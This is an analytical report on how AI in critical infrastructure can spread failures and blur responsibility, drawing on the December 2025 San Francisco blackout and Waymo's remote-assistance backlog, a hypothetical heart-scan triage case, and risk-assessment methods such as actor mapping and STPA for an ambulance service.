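AI adds dependencies that may not appear on any map of pipes and cables. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) lists demand forecasting, electric vehicle charging and predictive maintenance among AI's uses in energy. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* adds grid fault detection and traffic coordination. According to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, American operators also use AI to manage load in real time and, recently, have used groups of AI agents to support decisions.

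A forecasting model can fail during a cascade, when its forecasts matter most. When power returns after a long cut, heaters, fridges and car chargers all start at once. A model trained on ordinary days might underestimate that demand, and the line could trip again as soon as engineers reconnect it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue more generally in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for uncertainty that can be modelled statistically struggles with cascades and crises beyond its training assumptions.

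An error in a control system can spread faster than an error in a forecast, because the system opens a valve or switches a line without waiting for a person to act. Maintenance errors take longer to have an effect. If a model wrongly rates a backup pump as healthy, inspectors stop visiting it, and nobody notices the mistake until the main pump fails months later.

A shared supplier connects otherwise separate companies. If a power company and a water company rent the same AI model, they may make the same mistakes, as investment funds with similar models do. They can also lose the service at the same time. The water company may have a careful plan for a power cut but none for losing its control software at the same time as the power company loses its own.

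The loss of skilled staff is harder to see because nothing in the software changes. Suppose six people at a water company can balance the pumps by hand. After AI takes over the routine work, four retire and the company doesn't replace them. The remaining two can cover a failure at one site but not at three sites at once, so the company depends more on the AI model than it did before.

Kolt and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In one, a faulty AI controller at a wastewater plant releases untreated effluent. In the other, AI controls the water that cools data centres used to train or run AI. A fault there could overheat the data centre and shut down the AI services that run in it. If the water company's own controller is one of those services, the company loses the tool it needs to restore the cooling.

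### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A less dramatic chain of failures did happen on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

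According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it reported that they had worked in smaller outages.

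Queues of this kind get worse abruptly. Suppose ten assistants can together answer five requests a minute. If three requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits, but if eight arrive, the backlog grows by three a minute and reaches 180 cars after an hour. The last car will then wait 36 minutes and may block an ambulance.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. The agency filed it with the state regulator on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

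| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it is still serving the city |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
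| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about the same car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive writes that all the reported locations are clear |

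Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets, so the reports peaked after Waymo had acted.

The first event in the table comes close to the loop between power and communications, because a car got in the way of the people sent to deal with the cause of the blackout. But the filing does not show why the car had stopped, how long it was in the way or whether it prolonged the blackout.

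Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, so some cars stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. The car eventually drove on after 96% of the stops. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two. The city's records show that emergency workers moved a car at least four times.

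The driverless cars also disrupted emergency dispatch and public transport. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, while the emergency line was taking about 40% more calls than usual, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. One call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. The cars blocked public transport at least seven times and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes.

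The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that staff probably recorded too few because they were busy with the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself. Waymo has better data, but it asked the regulator to keep the details confidential. It refused in January to give a timeline, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the hearing in March 2026, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

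A test of a single car at a dark traffic light would probably have found nothing wrong, because the car would stop, request confirmation from a remote operator, get a quick answer and drive on. The problem appears only when many cars send requests to the same small group of operators at once. According to KQED, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

This seems to have been ordinary understaffing, which a planner could have predicted with a queueing formula, but only after asking what happens when a power company's failure affects every traffic light in a district. Waymo also had an earlier warning about its hotline. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

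Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out mobile networks. This could have prevented cars from reaching their remote assistants, and having more assistants on duty would not have helped. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation, so it is unclear whether lost connections played a part.

Waymo resumed most of its service the next day. It then updated its whole fleet's software to give the cars information about regional outages and make them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The city wanted the cars to receive its "avoid the area" messages directly, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required operators of driverless cars to connect emergency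 workers to a person within 30 seconds.

A storm on 18 November 2026 tested some of these changes. Waymo followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. This disruption was much smaller, but flooding is a different hazard from a blackout, so the storm does not show whether the backlog would return in another blackout.

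### Looking for fragility before a failure

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, conclude that AI is entering American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to protect it. They emphasise that AI helps to manage power and communications and also depends on them, as well as on water, to run. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to intervene during a failure or reverse the decision to rely on AI. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with.

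That history supports their argument for acting early, because keeping a manual control is cheaper than rebuilding one after the people who used it have left. It is a weaker guide to what will happen with AI, because utilities have had three decades to learn from the internet's problems and some may adopt AI more carefully.

It is difficult to tell which utilities are using AI carefully. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop a way of monitoring this, mainly in energy and water. There is little information on where operators use AI or how much they depend on it, so problems may build up unnoticed until something fails. The project distinguishes three dimensions of fragility: how much an organisation is exposed to AI, where the fragility comes from, and how well developed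 its risk management is. Possible sources include reliance on a few suppliers and the loss of workers' skills.

The blackout shows why the dimensions need to be measured separately. Waymo's exposure was 829 cars in the affected area. The system was fragile because all the cars shared one group of assistants. Waymo's measures included a hotline, but it failed when many people needed it. An inspector who checked only whether the hotline existed would have missed this.

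In their framework for energy companies, Pelekis and colleagues list the risks of cyberattacks, poor data management, loss of human oversight, environmental damage, unsafe predictions and discrimination. A developer can use the list to examine one AI system at a time. Suppose one system schedules electric car charging and another schedules water pumps. Both might pass every check, then overload a local transformer by drawing power during the same cheap hour. To find this problem, someone has to check what else uses the transformer.

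The older list covers how fairly the harm is distributed, which RAND Europe's three dimensions leave out. Pelekis and colleagues warn that paying people to shift their electricity use can favour richer households, because poorer ones may be unable to afford smart meters. A grid could score well on all three of RAND Europe's dimensions and still treat those households unfairly, so a good assessment would need both approaches.

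### Who loses service and who accepted the risk

A cascade affects some people sooner or more severely than others. When a building's water pumps stop, people on the top floors lose water first. A household with a solar battery may hardly notice a power cut that endangers a neighbour who uses an electric oxygen machine. These differences would exist without AI, but AI can make them worse. Suppose software ranks repairs by how many customers each hour of work reconnects. If two repairs take equally long, it will rank a street with 1,000 customers above one with 50, even if the smaller street has a care home. The software works as designed, and the average customer gets power back sooner.

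People also differ in how well they can recover. A shop that closes for an evening loses some sales, while a patient who waits another 40 minutes for an ambulance may lose much more. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient in San Francisco, so we cannot assume that the delay caused an injury. The delay still put the patient at risk, whether or not he or she had ever used a driverless taxi.

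Most of the people at risk never chose to depend on AI. In the United States, private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, according to OpenMined. Customers usually cannot switch water companies because they dislike how theirs controls its pumps. In San Francisco, even the city has little say over Waymo, because state agencies have most of the power to regulate it. In August 2026, eight months after the blackout, the state approved an expansion of Waymo's service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and its entry into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

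Residents do benefit from the technology. Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is roughly right, the cars that delayed the ambulance also made its patient safer on most days. Elected governments also regularly accept risks for their citizens, such as when they approve a dam or an airport.

These benefits are a reason to allow driverless cars, but they do not justify every risk the cars bring. Waymo could have kept the everyday safety benefit and had more people ready to answer calls in a blackout. Because it did not, the city's dispatchers and firefighters had to deal with cars that Waymo's own staff could not reach in time. The residents' complaint is therefore strongest where a company saves money by relying on public services as its backup.

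### AI that detects and contains failures

AI can also make cascades less likely. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes that much industrial equipment still runs on systems as old as Windows 95, which cannot support modern security software. AI can instead monitor the network connecting the machines and cut a harmful connection before an attack reaches the physical controls. Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* describes early warnings and simulated copies of cities that help planners prepare for floods. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) argues that the AI systems that help attackers find software weaknesses can also help defenders, if governments organise the work.

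These uses are plausible, but the three publications mostly describe what AI could do and don't compare how often similar utilities failed with and without it. Automatic disconnection can also cut legitimate connections. If a utility has 10,000 legitimate connections a day and its software wrongly cuts one in a thousand, it will cut ten a day, and one of them may be the link between a control room and a pump.

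The San Francisco case offers some evidence on both sides. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out, and the company could correct a problem in every car with one software update, which no city could do for its human drivers. But because the cars ran the same software, many of them ended up in the same queue.

Sharma and Pursiainen propose limited autonomy for AI in infrastructure, with four kinds of human oversight matched to how complex a task is and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a system might cut off a suspicious office computer by itself but need an engineer's approval to disconnect a pumping station. The engineer would have to be available when many systems need approval at once.

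The network model gives the strongest theoretical reason to use AI for early detection. With four links per node, 37% of the system keeps working if 62% of the nodes survive the initial damage, but nothing works if only 60% survive. Near that threshold, an AI tool that saved two nodes in every hundred could prevent a complete collapse, and one that wrongly disconnected two in every hundred could cause one.

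## Who is responsible when no single part is at fault

After the San Francisco blackout, the city could complain to Waymo, which had decided how many people would answer its cars' requests. Sometimes no one is so obviously at fault. In one hypothetical case, a hospital, an insurer and the supplier of an AI model all follow good practice.

The model gives each patient who needs a heart scan an urgency score from 0 to 100. The supplier has locked the model and checked its accuracy on every large group of patients. The insurer approves a scan at once if the score is above 65, and otherwise passes the request to a human reviewer, who takes ten days. The scan takes place two weeks after approval. Seasonal farm workers change clinics often, so their records are short and the model scores them a little lower. A typical farm worker gets 68, while a patient with the same symptoms and a long record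 gets 72. At first this makes no difference, because both scores are above 65 and both patients wait two weeks.

Doctors then notice that fuller notes lead to higher scores, so they write more about the patients they know well. More requests pass the threshold, and the insurer raises it to 70 to keep reviewing the same share. The farm workers still score 68, so they wait 24 days. Of the 300 referred in a year, nine have a heart attack soon afterwards, compared with about six if the wait had been 14 days.

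The insurer does not know which patients are farm workers. The supplier never sees the threshold or the waiting times, and nobody has told the hospital that the threshold changed.

### Intention, knowledge and control

According to Svetlova, most ethical theories connect people to outcomes through intention, knowledge and control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly lists some control over events and knowledge of the possible consequences among the usual conditions for holding a person responsible. All three connections are weaker when an outcome results from interactions between the parts of a system.

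Floridi (2016) explains in *Faultless responsibility* that if Alice means to cause one thing and Bob means to cause another, and the two together cause a third, it does not follow that they meant to cause the third. Similarly, the doctors meant to keep good notes and the insurer meant to catch unnecessary scans, but neither meant to delay anyone's care.

Each organisation also knows only part of what is happening, and that knowledge goes out of date as the others adapt. The supplier's tests were sound when it ran them, but doctors later changed their notes.

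Control is weaker because the effect of any change depends on how others respond. The supplier could add four points to the score of anyone with a short record, which would bring the farm workers up to 72. But more requests would then pass, and the insurer might raise its threshold again.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The *problem of many hands*, a phrase associated with the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Suppose ten officials each approve part of a bridge, two of them skip a check, and the bridge falls. Somebody is at fault, but investigators may struggle to find out who. Floridi regards such cases as difficult in practice but not in principle, because the harm comes from acts that were already wrong. He considers cases harder when every act is morally neutral by itself.

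The *responsibility gap* has a different source and can arise with just one maker, one operator and one machine. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

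Someone who could not predict a harm may still be responsible for it. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite someone, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. Matthias's argument is stronger when the maker could not have foreseen even the kind of harm.

Neither idea quite fits the heart scans, because no official skipped a check and the model did not learn after its release. The gap comes from people adapting to a locked model. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things" to the problem of many hands, because an outcome can also depend on how technologies interact with one another and with people. In the heart scan case, the things include a score and a threshold that two organisations set separately.

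Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, or who deserves blame. Even if nobody deserves blame for the delay, somebody may still owe the farm workers an explanation or have a duty to prevent another one.

### Harm with nobody at fault

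The philosopher Aaron James, whom Svetlova quotes, argues that moral principles exist to guide people's conduct, so they can demand only what people can do, given what they can know. He accepts that, because people's knowledge and powers are limited, the outcome can be terrible even when everyone does what morality requires. On this view, nobody is to blame for the three extra heart attacks.

According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, he thinks fairness requires taking reasonably available precautions that make a risk a good bargain for each person who bears it. The reply argues that people who have good reason to take part in connected activities share a duty to ensure that the resulting risks are fairly distributed and well regulated.

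The higher threshold probably fails James's test. It may save the insurer money and lower everyone's premiums slightly, but a farm worker with a heart condition would hardly accept ten more days of waiting in return. The hospital, the supplier and the insurer therefore share a duty to change the arrangement. But it is unclear which of them has to act first, and the three organisations may never meet.

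### Full responsibility for everyone involved

Floridi thinks "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility" too easily. He starts from the people or environment harmed, not from anyone's intentions. His procedure is to identify the harmful outcome and everyone whose actions helped cause it, then hold each of them fully responsible by default. The hospital, the supplier and the insurer would each be responsible for the whole delay, not for a third of it. They would then change what they do and repeat the process until the outcome was acceptable.

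The idea comes partly from neural network training, where an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. It also borrows from *strict liability*, the legal rule that can make people pay for damage even if they were not careless, such as damage done by an animal they keep.

Two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court show when the default should not apply. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three riders fully responsible, because each could easily fix the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others on a river where the law allowed only three to moor next to one another. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not move nearly as easily. By this reasoning the insurer bears most of the responsibility for the delayed scans, since it can change a number in its software,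 while the supplier would have to retrain and retest a model.

One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi concedes that this is sometimes true and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he relies on everyone knowing the rule in advance, so that it serves to prevent harm rather than to punish. That works well for cyclists, who can see a third rider coming, but less well for the insurer, which cannot see the farm workers in its data. Still, if the insurer knew it would be fully responsible for delays, it would have a reason to ask the hospital how long patients were waiting.

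Deciding who belongs to the network is a bigger problem. The doctors who wrote better notes also helped cause the delay, and holding them fully responsible might make them write worse ones. Floridi recognises that his rule could make people too cautious or drive them out of useful activities. He suggests incentives, something like insurance, and responsibility in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the harm. These changes are sensible, but they bring back the question of what each party could have done, which the rule was meant to avoid.

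### Answers owed to those affected

Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible. His main addition is to consider the people affected by decisions made with AI, who may demand reasons for those decisions. Svetlova quotes him as saying that responsibility "also means answerability" towards these people. Developers and users can owe them an explanation even if they have done nothing that deserves punishment.

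Suppose a farm worker asks why she has waited 24 days for a scan. The hospital says the insurer had not approved it, the insurer says her score was below its threshold, and the supplier says the score reflected her record. All three replies are true, but she still doesn't know why her neighbour, who has the same symptoms, waited only 14 days. To answer her, the organisations would have to combine what they know. She would naturally ask the hospital, so its contracts should give it the right to get information from the insurer and the supplier.

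Better software can provide only part of the answer. The model might show that a short record lowered her score by four points, but it could not explain why the insurer had decided that 68 was too low. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* argues that some demands for answers from an AI system are worth satisfying, even though making them can seem strange. *Find the Gap* directs these demands to the people who design and use the system, because they can understand moral reasons and act on them. It also puts more weight on improving their future conduct than on blame, so a good answer would tell the farm worker what the insurer will change.

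Answerability works only if people know there is something to ask about. A patient sees her own waiting time, not the average for farm workers. A hospital can at least contact its patients, but the difficulty is worse in finance because, as Svetlova points out, traders and the people they put at risk do not know one another and cannot talk directly.

### Liability fixed in advance

Sanyal and colleagues want the law to settle who is liable before anything goes wrong. They would have it define the duties of developers, operators and end-users, so that a person or organisation is always accountable for a malfunction or unintended outcome. They argue that developers and operators will take more care if they have "skin in the game". Their model is financial regulation, which can hold directors personally accountable for what their company does.

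How well liability rules would protect the farm workers depends on their wording. If the rules make the supplier liable for inaccurate scores and the insurer liable for wrongful refusals, nobody is liable for the delay, because neither of these happened. If the rules instead make the hospital liable whenever an urgent scan takes more than 14 days, the farm workers can claim without knowing anything about scores or thresholds. The hospital would also have a strong reason to make the insurer announce any change to its threshold. In systems whose parts adapt to one another, it therefore seems better to attach liability to outcomes than to a list of causes drawn up in advance.

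The hospital may therefore pay for a decision the insurer made. It can try to recover the money through its contract, but a small rural hospital may have little power to negotiate with a national insurer. Choosing one liable party in advance makes compensation easier, but that party may not be the one most at fault.

### What each party could and should have known

The *ethics of complexity*, which Svetlova takes from the philosopher Paul Cilliers and his colleagues, starts from the fact that nobody can fully know a complex system. Applying it means looking for the source of a failure both in the parts and in the relations between them.

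Svetlova contrasts this with a more familiar view of ignorance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin criticised customers, banks, rating agencies and regulators for not understanding the products they dealt with. He proposed that they develop virtues such as the love of knowledge, the courage to revise a belief and the humility to listen to others. This remedy suits a banker who never read the contract, but it is less helpful to someone who has enquired carefully and still can't find out how her program will interact with a hundred others.

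Svetlova keeps the duty to know but limits it to what a person could reasonably find out. Ignorance is blameworthy if someone could and should have known better. The three organisations in the case then come out differently:

| | Could have known | Could not have known alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Short records lower the score slightly | Where the insurer would set its threshold |
| Insurer | A higher threshold delays everyone just below it | That many of those people were farm workers |
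| Hospital | Farm workers were waiting longer | That a new threshold was the reason |

The supplier should have told its customers about the short records, because a four-point difference matters a great deal to anyone who uses a cut-off. The insurer should have checked whom a new threshold would affect before introducing it. The hospital could be excused for not knowing at first, but about 25 farm workers are referred every month, and a ten-day difference would have been obvious in its own booking records. After six months it should have known about the delay, even though it could not have explained it.

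Judging the relations between organisations also reveals a problem that judging each one separately might miss. The supplier tested the score as a way for doctors to rank patients, but the insurer used it to decide who needed a review. Nobody had the job of checking whether a score good enough for ranking was also good enough for the insurer's decision.

Svetlova proposes *ethical intermediaries* for such jobs. Professional associations or the "system-wide intelligence hubs" that the World Economic Forum has suggested for finance could take on the role. The intermediaries would gather knowledge that no single firm has, consult the people affected and speak for those who cannot hold a firm to account. They would also record what nobody knows, including what nobody is likely to find out. In the hospital case, an intermediary with access to the scores, the threshold and the waiting times could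 find the cause of the delay in an afternoon.

Such a body would need sensitive medical data, and a professional association might be reluctant to criticise the companies that employ its members. It could also become one more party among the many that share responsibility. Svetlova writes that the obligation to know should remain "at the systems level", because individual firms cannot fulfil it. That seems right for knowledge of the whole system. But if the hospital assumed that somebody else would therefore watch its waiting times, the intermediary would leave the farm workers worse off.

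### Complexity as an excuse

A company can misuse this analysis to avoid blame, because its lawyers may say that nobody could have prevented harm from a system that nobody can fully understand. Calling a system complex may also affect how people think before anything goes wrong. Svetlova cites an observation by West, who writes on quantitative methods in finance, that people in financial markets tend to consider their moral obligations less as complexity increases.

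The opposite mistake is to blame the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The hospital's booking clerk is in this position. She saw "awaiting approval" on her screen for ten days, and an inquiry might conclude that she should have telephoned the insurer, although she had hundreds of requests to handle and no way of knowing that this one was urgent.

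The two mistakes can reinforce each other, as when a company says that its software is too complex to explain and that the operator should have intervened. Assigning liability in advance could have the same result if the person named is a junior employee. Sanyal and colleagues also want humans to be able to override AI in critical infrastructure, and say these people need special skills and training. The people in this role would also need enough time and authority to refuse.

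Even a correct finding of individual fault can leave the larger problem unaddressed. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that obtained people's data for targeted political advertising. Public anger and regulators' attention focused on the illegal data sharing, so the wider use of AI to target voters could continue.

The best reply to the excuse that nobody could have predicted the harm is that imposing an unknown risk on other people is itself a choice. Someone who throws bricks over a high wall cannot defend himself by saying that he couldn't see who was on the other side, because his ignorance was a reason not to throw them. Similarly, if the insurer says that nobody could have predicted the effects of its new threshold, we can ask why it introduced the change for every patient on the same day, when it could have started with one hospital,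 and why it never checked what happened.

This reply has limits, because not changing anything also has unknown risks. Without the model, urgent patients might wait behind people who could safely have waited longer. Introducing the model is easier to defend when the change starts small and somebody can reverse it.

People do sometimes judge such choices in advance. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues describe a study suggesting that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a disease. Its reviewers worried that publishing it might lead more people to take antibiotics and so increase resistance. The researchers had done nothing wrong, and nobody knew how many doctors would change their prescriptions, but the reviewers could still ask whether and how to publish the study.

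### Duties that survive ignorance

Monitoring is the hospital's clearest duty because the hospital can do it without predicting how doctors and insurers will adapt. It can compare waiting times between groups every month. It has the data, and no one else can do this as cheaply.

Each organisation should also disclose what the others need to know. The insurer can announce a new threshold without revealing how it sets its premiums, and the supplier can warn about short records without publishing the model. If the hospital finds a delay, it should tell the patients, who may want to go elsewhere while there is still time.

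Anyone who puts others at risk in ways they can't foresee should be able to stop, but it matters which part they stop. If the hospital turned off the model, it would also lose its ranking of urgent patients. Putting the threshold back to 65 would end the extra delay but lead to some unnecessary scans. So the insurer needs a quick way to reverse its decision, and the hospital needs someone at the insurer who will answer the telephone.

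Compensation raises a problem of proof. Nine farm workers had heart attacks and about six would have had them anyway, so the chance that the delay caused any one attack is about a third. A court that required each worker to show that the delay was more likely than not the cause would compensate none of them, although the delay probably caused three of the nine attacks. A fund could instead pay each worker a third of the full amount. If the full amount were £90,000, each would receive £30,000, for a total of £270,000, the same as paying three workers in full.

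The three organisations could pay into the fund in proportion to what they gain from the system, without first agreeing on who was at fault. But a company that saves more from automation than it pays into the fund might treat the payments as a business cost and leave the threshold unchanged. Compensation would also arrive after the heart attacks, so it cannot replace the other duties.

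## Assessing and limiting the risk in practice

Anyone with a duty to monitor an AI system has to decide what to watch and when to stop. Organisations usually begin with a *risk register*, a table of what could go wrong, with scores for likelihood and severity and a precaution for each item. A complex-systems assessment instead begins with the people around the AI and how they may respond to it.

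An ambulance service takes 200 emergency calls a day, 40 from care homes and 160 from the public. It buys a locked AI model that listens to each call and puts it in a top or a lower band. Fifty patients a day need help urgently, ten of them in care homes. For simplicity, suppose the model at first puts exactly those 50 in the top band. The service has enough ambulances to reach 60 patients a day quickly.

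### The risk register

| Risk | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks an urgent call too low | 2 | 5 | 10 | Test it on recorded calls; let call handlers raise the rank |
| It makes more mistakes with some accents | 3 | 4 | 12 | Test each group separately |
| The software stops working | 2 | 4 | 8 | Practise ranking calls by hand |
| Someone steals patients' records | 2 | 3 | 6 | Encrypt them |

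*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) describes several established engineering methods for finding dangers like these. Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault in one component and works forward. Both need a model of how faults lead to failures, so they are less useful for dangers that arise without a fault.

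### Mapping who responds to what

Paz suggests mapping the wider system by asking four questions: who the actors are, how decisions are divided among them, where their incentives conflict, and which feedback loops amplify or dampen harm. A map for the ambulance service might begin like this.

| Actor | Responds to | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home staff | Which descriptions bring an ambulance quickly | Use those words for patients who could wait |
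| Members of the public | A long wait | Ring again or drive to hospital |
| Call handlers | The model's record so far | Stop questioning its rankings |
| Managers | A target for top-band calls | Move ambulances away from lower-band calls |
| Hospital staff | Several ambulances arriving together | Keep crews waiting outside |
| The model's supplier | Records of past calls | Retrain the model |

Care-home staff ring often enough to notice that "struggling to breathe" brings help sooner. If they begin to say it about patients who could wait, those patients get an ambulance quickly, and other homes have a reason to copy them. A second loop starts when people in the lower band ring again because nobody has come. Their calls keep the handlers busy, so new callers take longer to get through. Retraining on the service's own records could create a third loop, as in the simulated hospitals.

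The map should also show the dependencies. Crews cannot leave the hospital until someone takes over care of their patient. The service borrows ambulances from its neighbour on busy nights, and both depend on the same telephone network.

McDermid and colleagues point out that choices about where the map ends reflect the biases of the people who make them. Managers who draw the map alone may leave out their own target. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) proposes that risk assessments model short- and long-term feedback and give the public a larger role. Here that could mean asking care-home staff how they decide what to say on the telephone.

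### Simulating plausible responses

Suppose that, of the 30 care-home patients a day who could wait, some now enter the top band because of how staff describe them. The service cannot tell top-band calls apart, so each has the same chance of a quick response.

| Non-urgent care-home calls that use the wording | Calls in the top band | Urgent patients reached quickly | Urgent patients who wait longer |
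|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 of 30 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 of 30 | 70 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 of 30 | 80 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The first ten calls use up spare capacity, so they do no harm to urgent patients. Every call after that delays a patient. Four fifths of the delayed patients are members of the public, who did nothing to cause the problem.

The register has no entry for this problem. Its first item covers urgent calls that the model ranks too low, but here the model still puts every urgent call in the top band. Those patients wait because other callers are now in that band too. Retesting the model on last year's recordings would not reveal the problem, because the score would be the same as before.

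A simulation like this cannot show which row of the table will come true. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, similarly argues that such models are valuable for revealing unintended consequences and adaptive responses, not for prediction. The simulation does show that the assumption that matters most is how many care-home staff change their wording. Applying that assumption to everyone would be a mistake, because most members of the public rarely ring for an ambulance and so have little chance to learn which words work. Paz recommends modelling different types of actor separately for this reason.

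### Choosing warning signs and stopping points

The model normally puts 25% of care-home calls in the top band. The spare capacity runs out when that share reaches 50%, so the service could investigate at 35%. It should use weekly figures because, with 40 care-home calls a day, the share would reach 35% by chance on about one day in ten, but hardly ever over a week.

A flu outbreak would also raise the share. The service can tell an outbreak from a change in wording by checking what crews find on arrival. In an outbreak, most top-band patients would still need urgent help. If the wording has changed, only ten of the 14 care-home patients in the top band at the 35% mark would need it.

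The service then has to decide whether to keep using the model. Suppose that before it bought the model, call handlers got ambulances quickly to 40 of the 50 urgent patients. The model still does better than that with 20 extra calls in the top band, so turning it off would delay more people, but it does worse with 30. McDermid and colleagues describe a French safety principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. By that standard, the service should return to the old method if fewer than 40 urgent patients get an ambulance quickly with the model.

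The service could take a less drastic step much earlier, at the 35% mark, by having a nurse question care-home callers before the model's ranking takes effect. At six minutes a call, this would take four hours a day. The service could try this in one district first, and should name the person who can order the step without waiting for a meeting.

### What the map adds and what it misses

The map also shows an ethical risk that comes from other people's learning. A care home that continues to describe its patients accurately is worse off than one that exaggerates, because its urgent patients wait behind the other home's minor cases. This wrongs the accurate home's residents even if none of them dies. The managers' target may create another risk. If they move ambulances to protect the figure they report for top-band calls, someone with a broken hip could lie on the floor for hours without affecting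 it.

The map leaves out the theft of patients' records, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone adapting to the model. It could also miss the model's difficulty with accents, which is present from the first day and shows up in an ordinary test. People who never call are even easier to overlook. Someone who fears that an ambulance crew will report her to the immigration authorities doesn't appear in the call records, so an analyst who studies responses to the model may never think of her.

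A map also cannot settle which patients the service should reach first. Some people would give priority to the patient most likely to die within the hour, others to the patient treatment would help most. A simulation can compare the results of each rule, but someone still has to choose one and defend it to the people who wait. The service therefore needs the register and a public debate about priorities as well as the map.

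### STPA and "Safer Complex Systems"

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is closely related to this kind of assessment. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from a theory that treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The analyst then examines whether it could be dangerous to omit each action, to take it at all, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

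For the action "send an ambulance", she would consider the patient who gets none, the minor case that takes the last free crew, the urgent case that waits behind a minor one, and the crew that leaves for another call too soon. Then she would look for causes. The dispatcher might get the order wrong, for example, because a caller who has learned what to say has given a false picture of a patient. STPA could therefore find the care-home problem.

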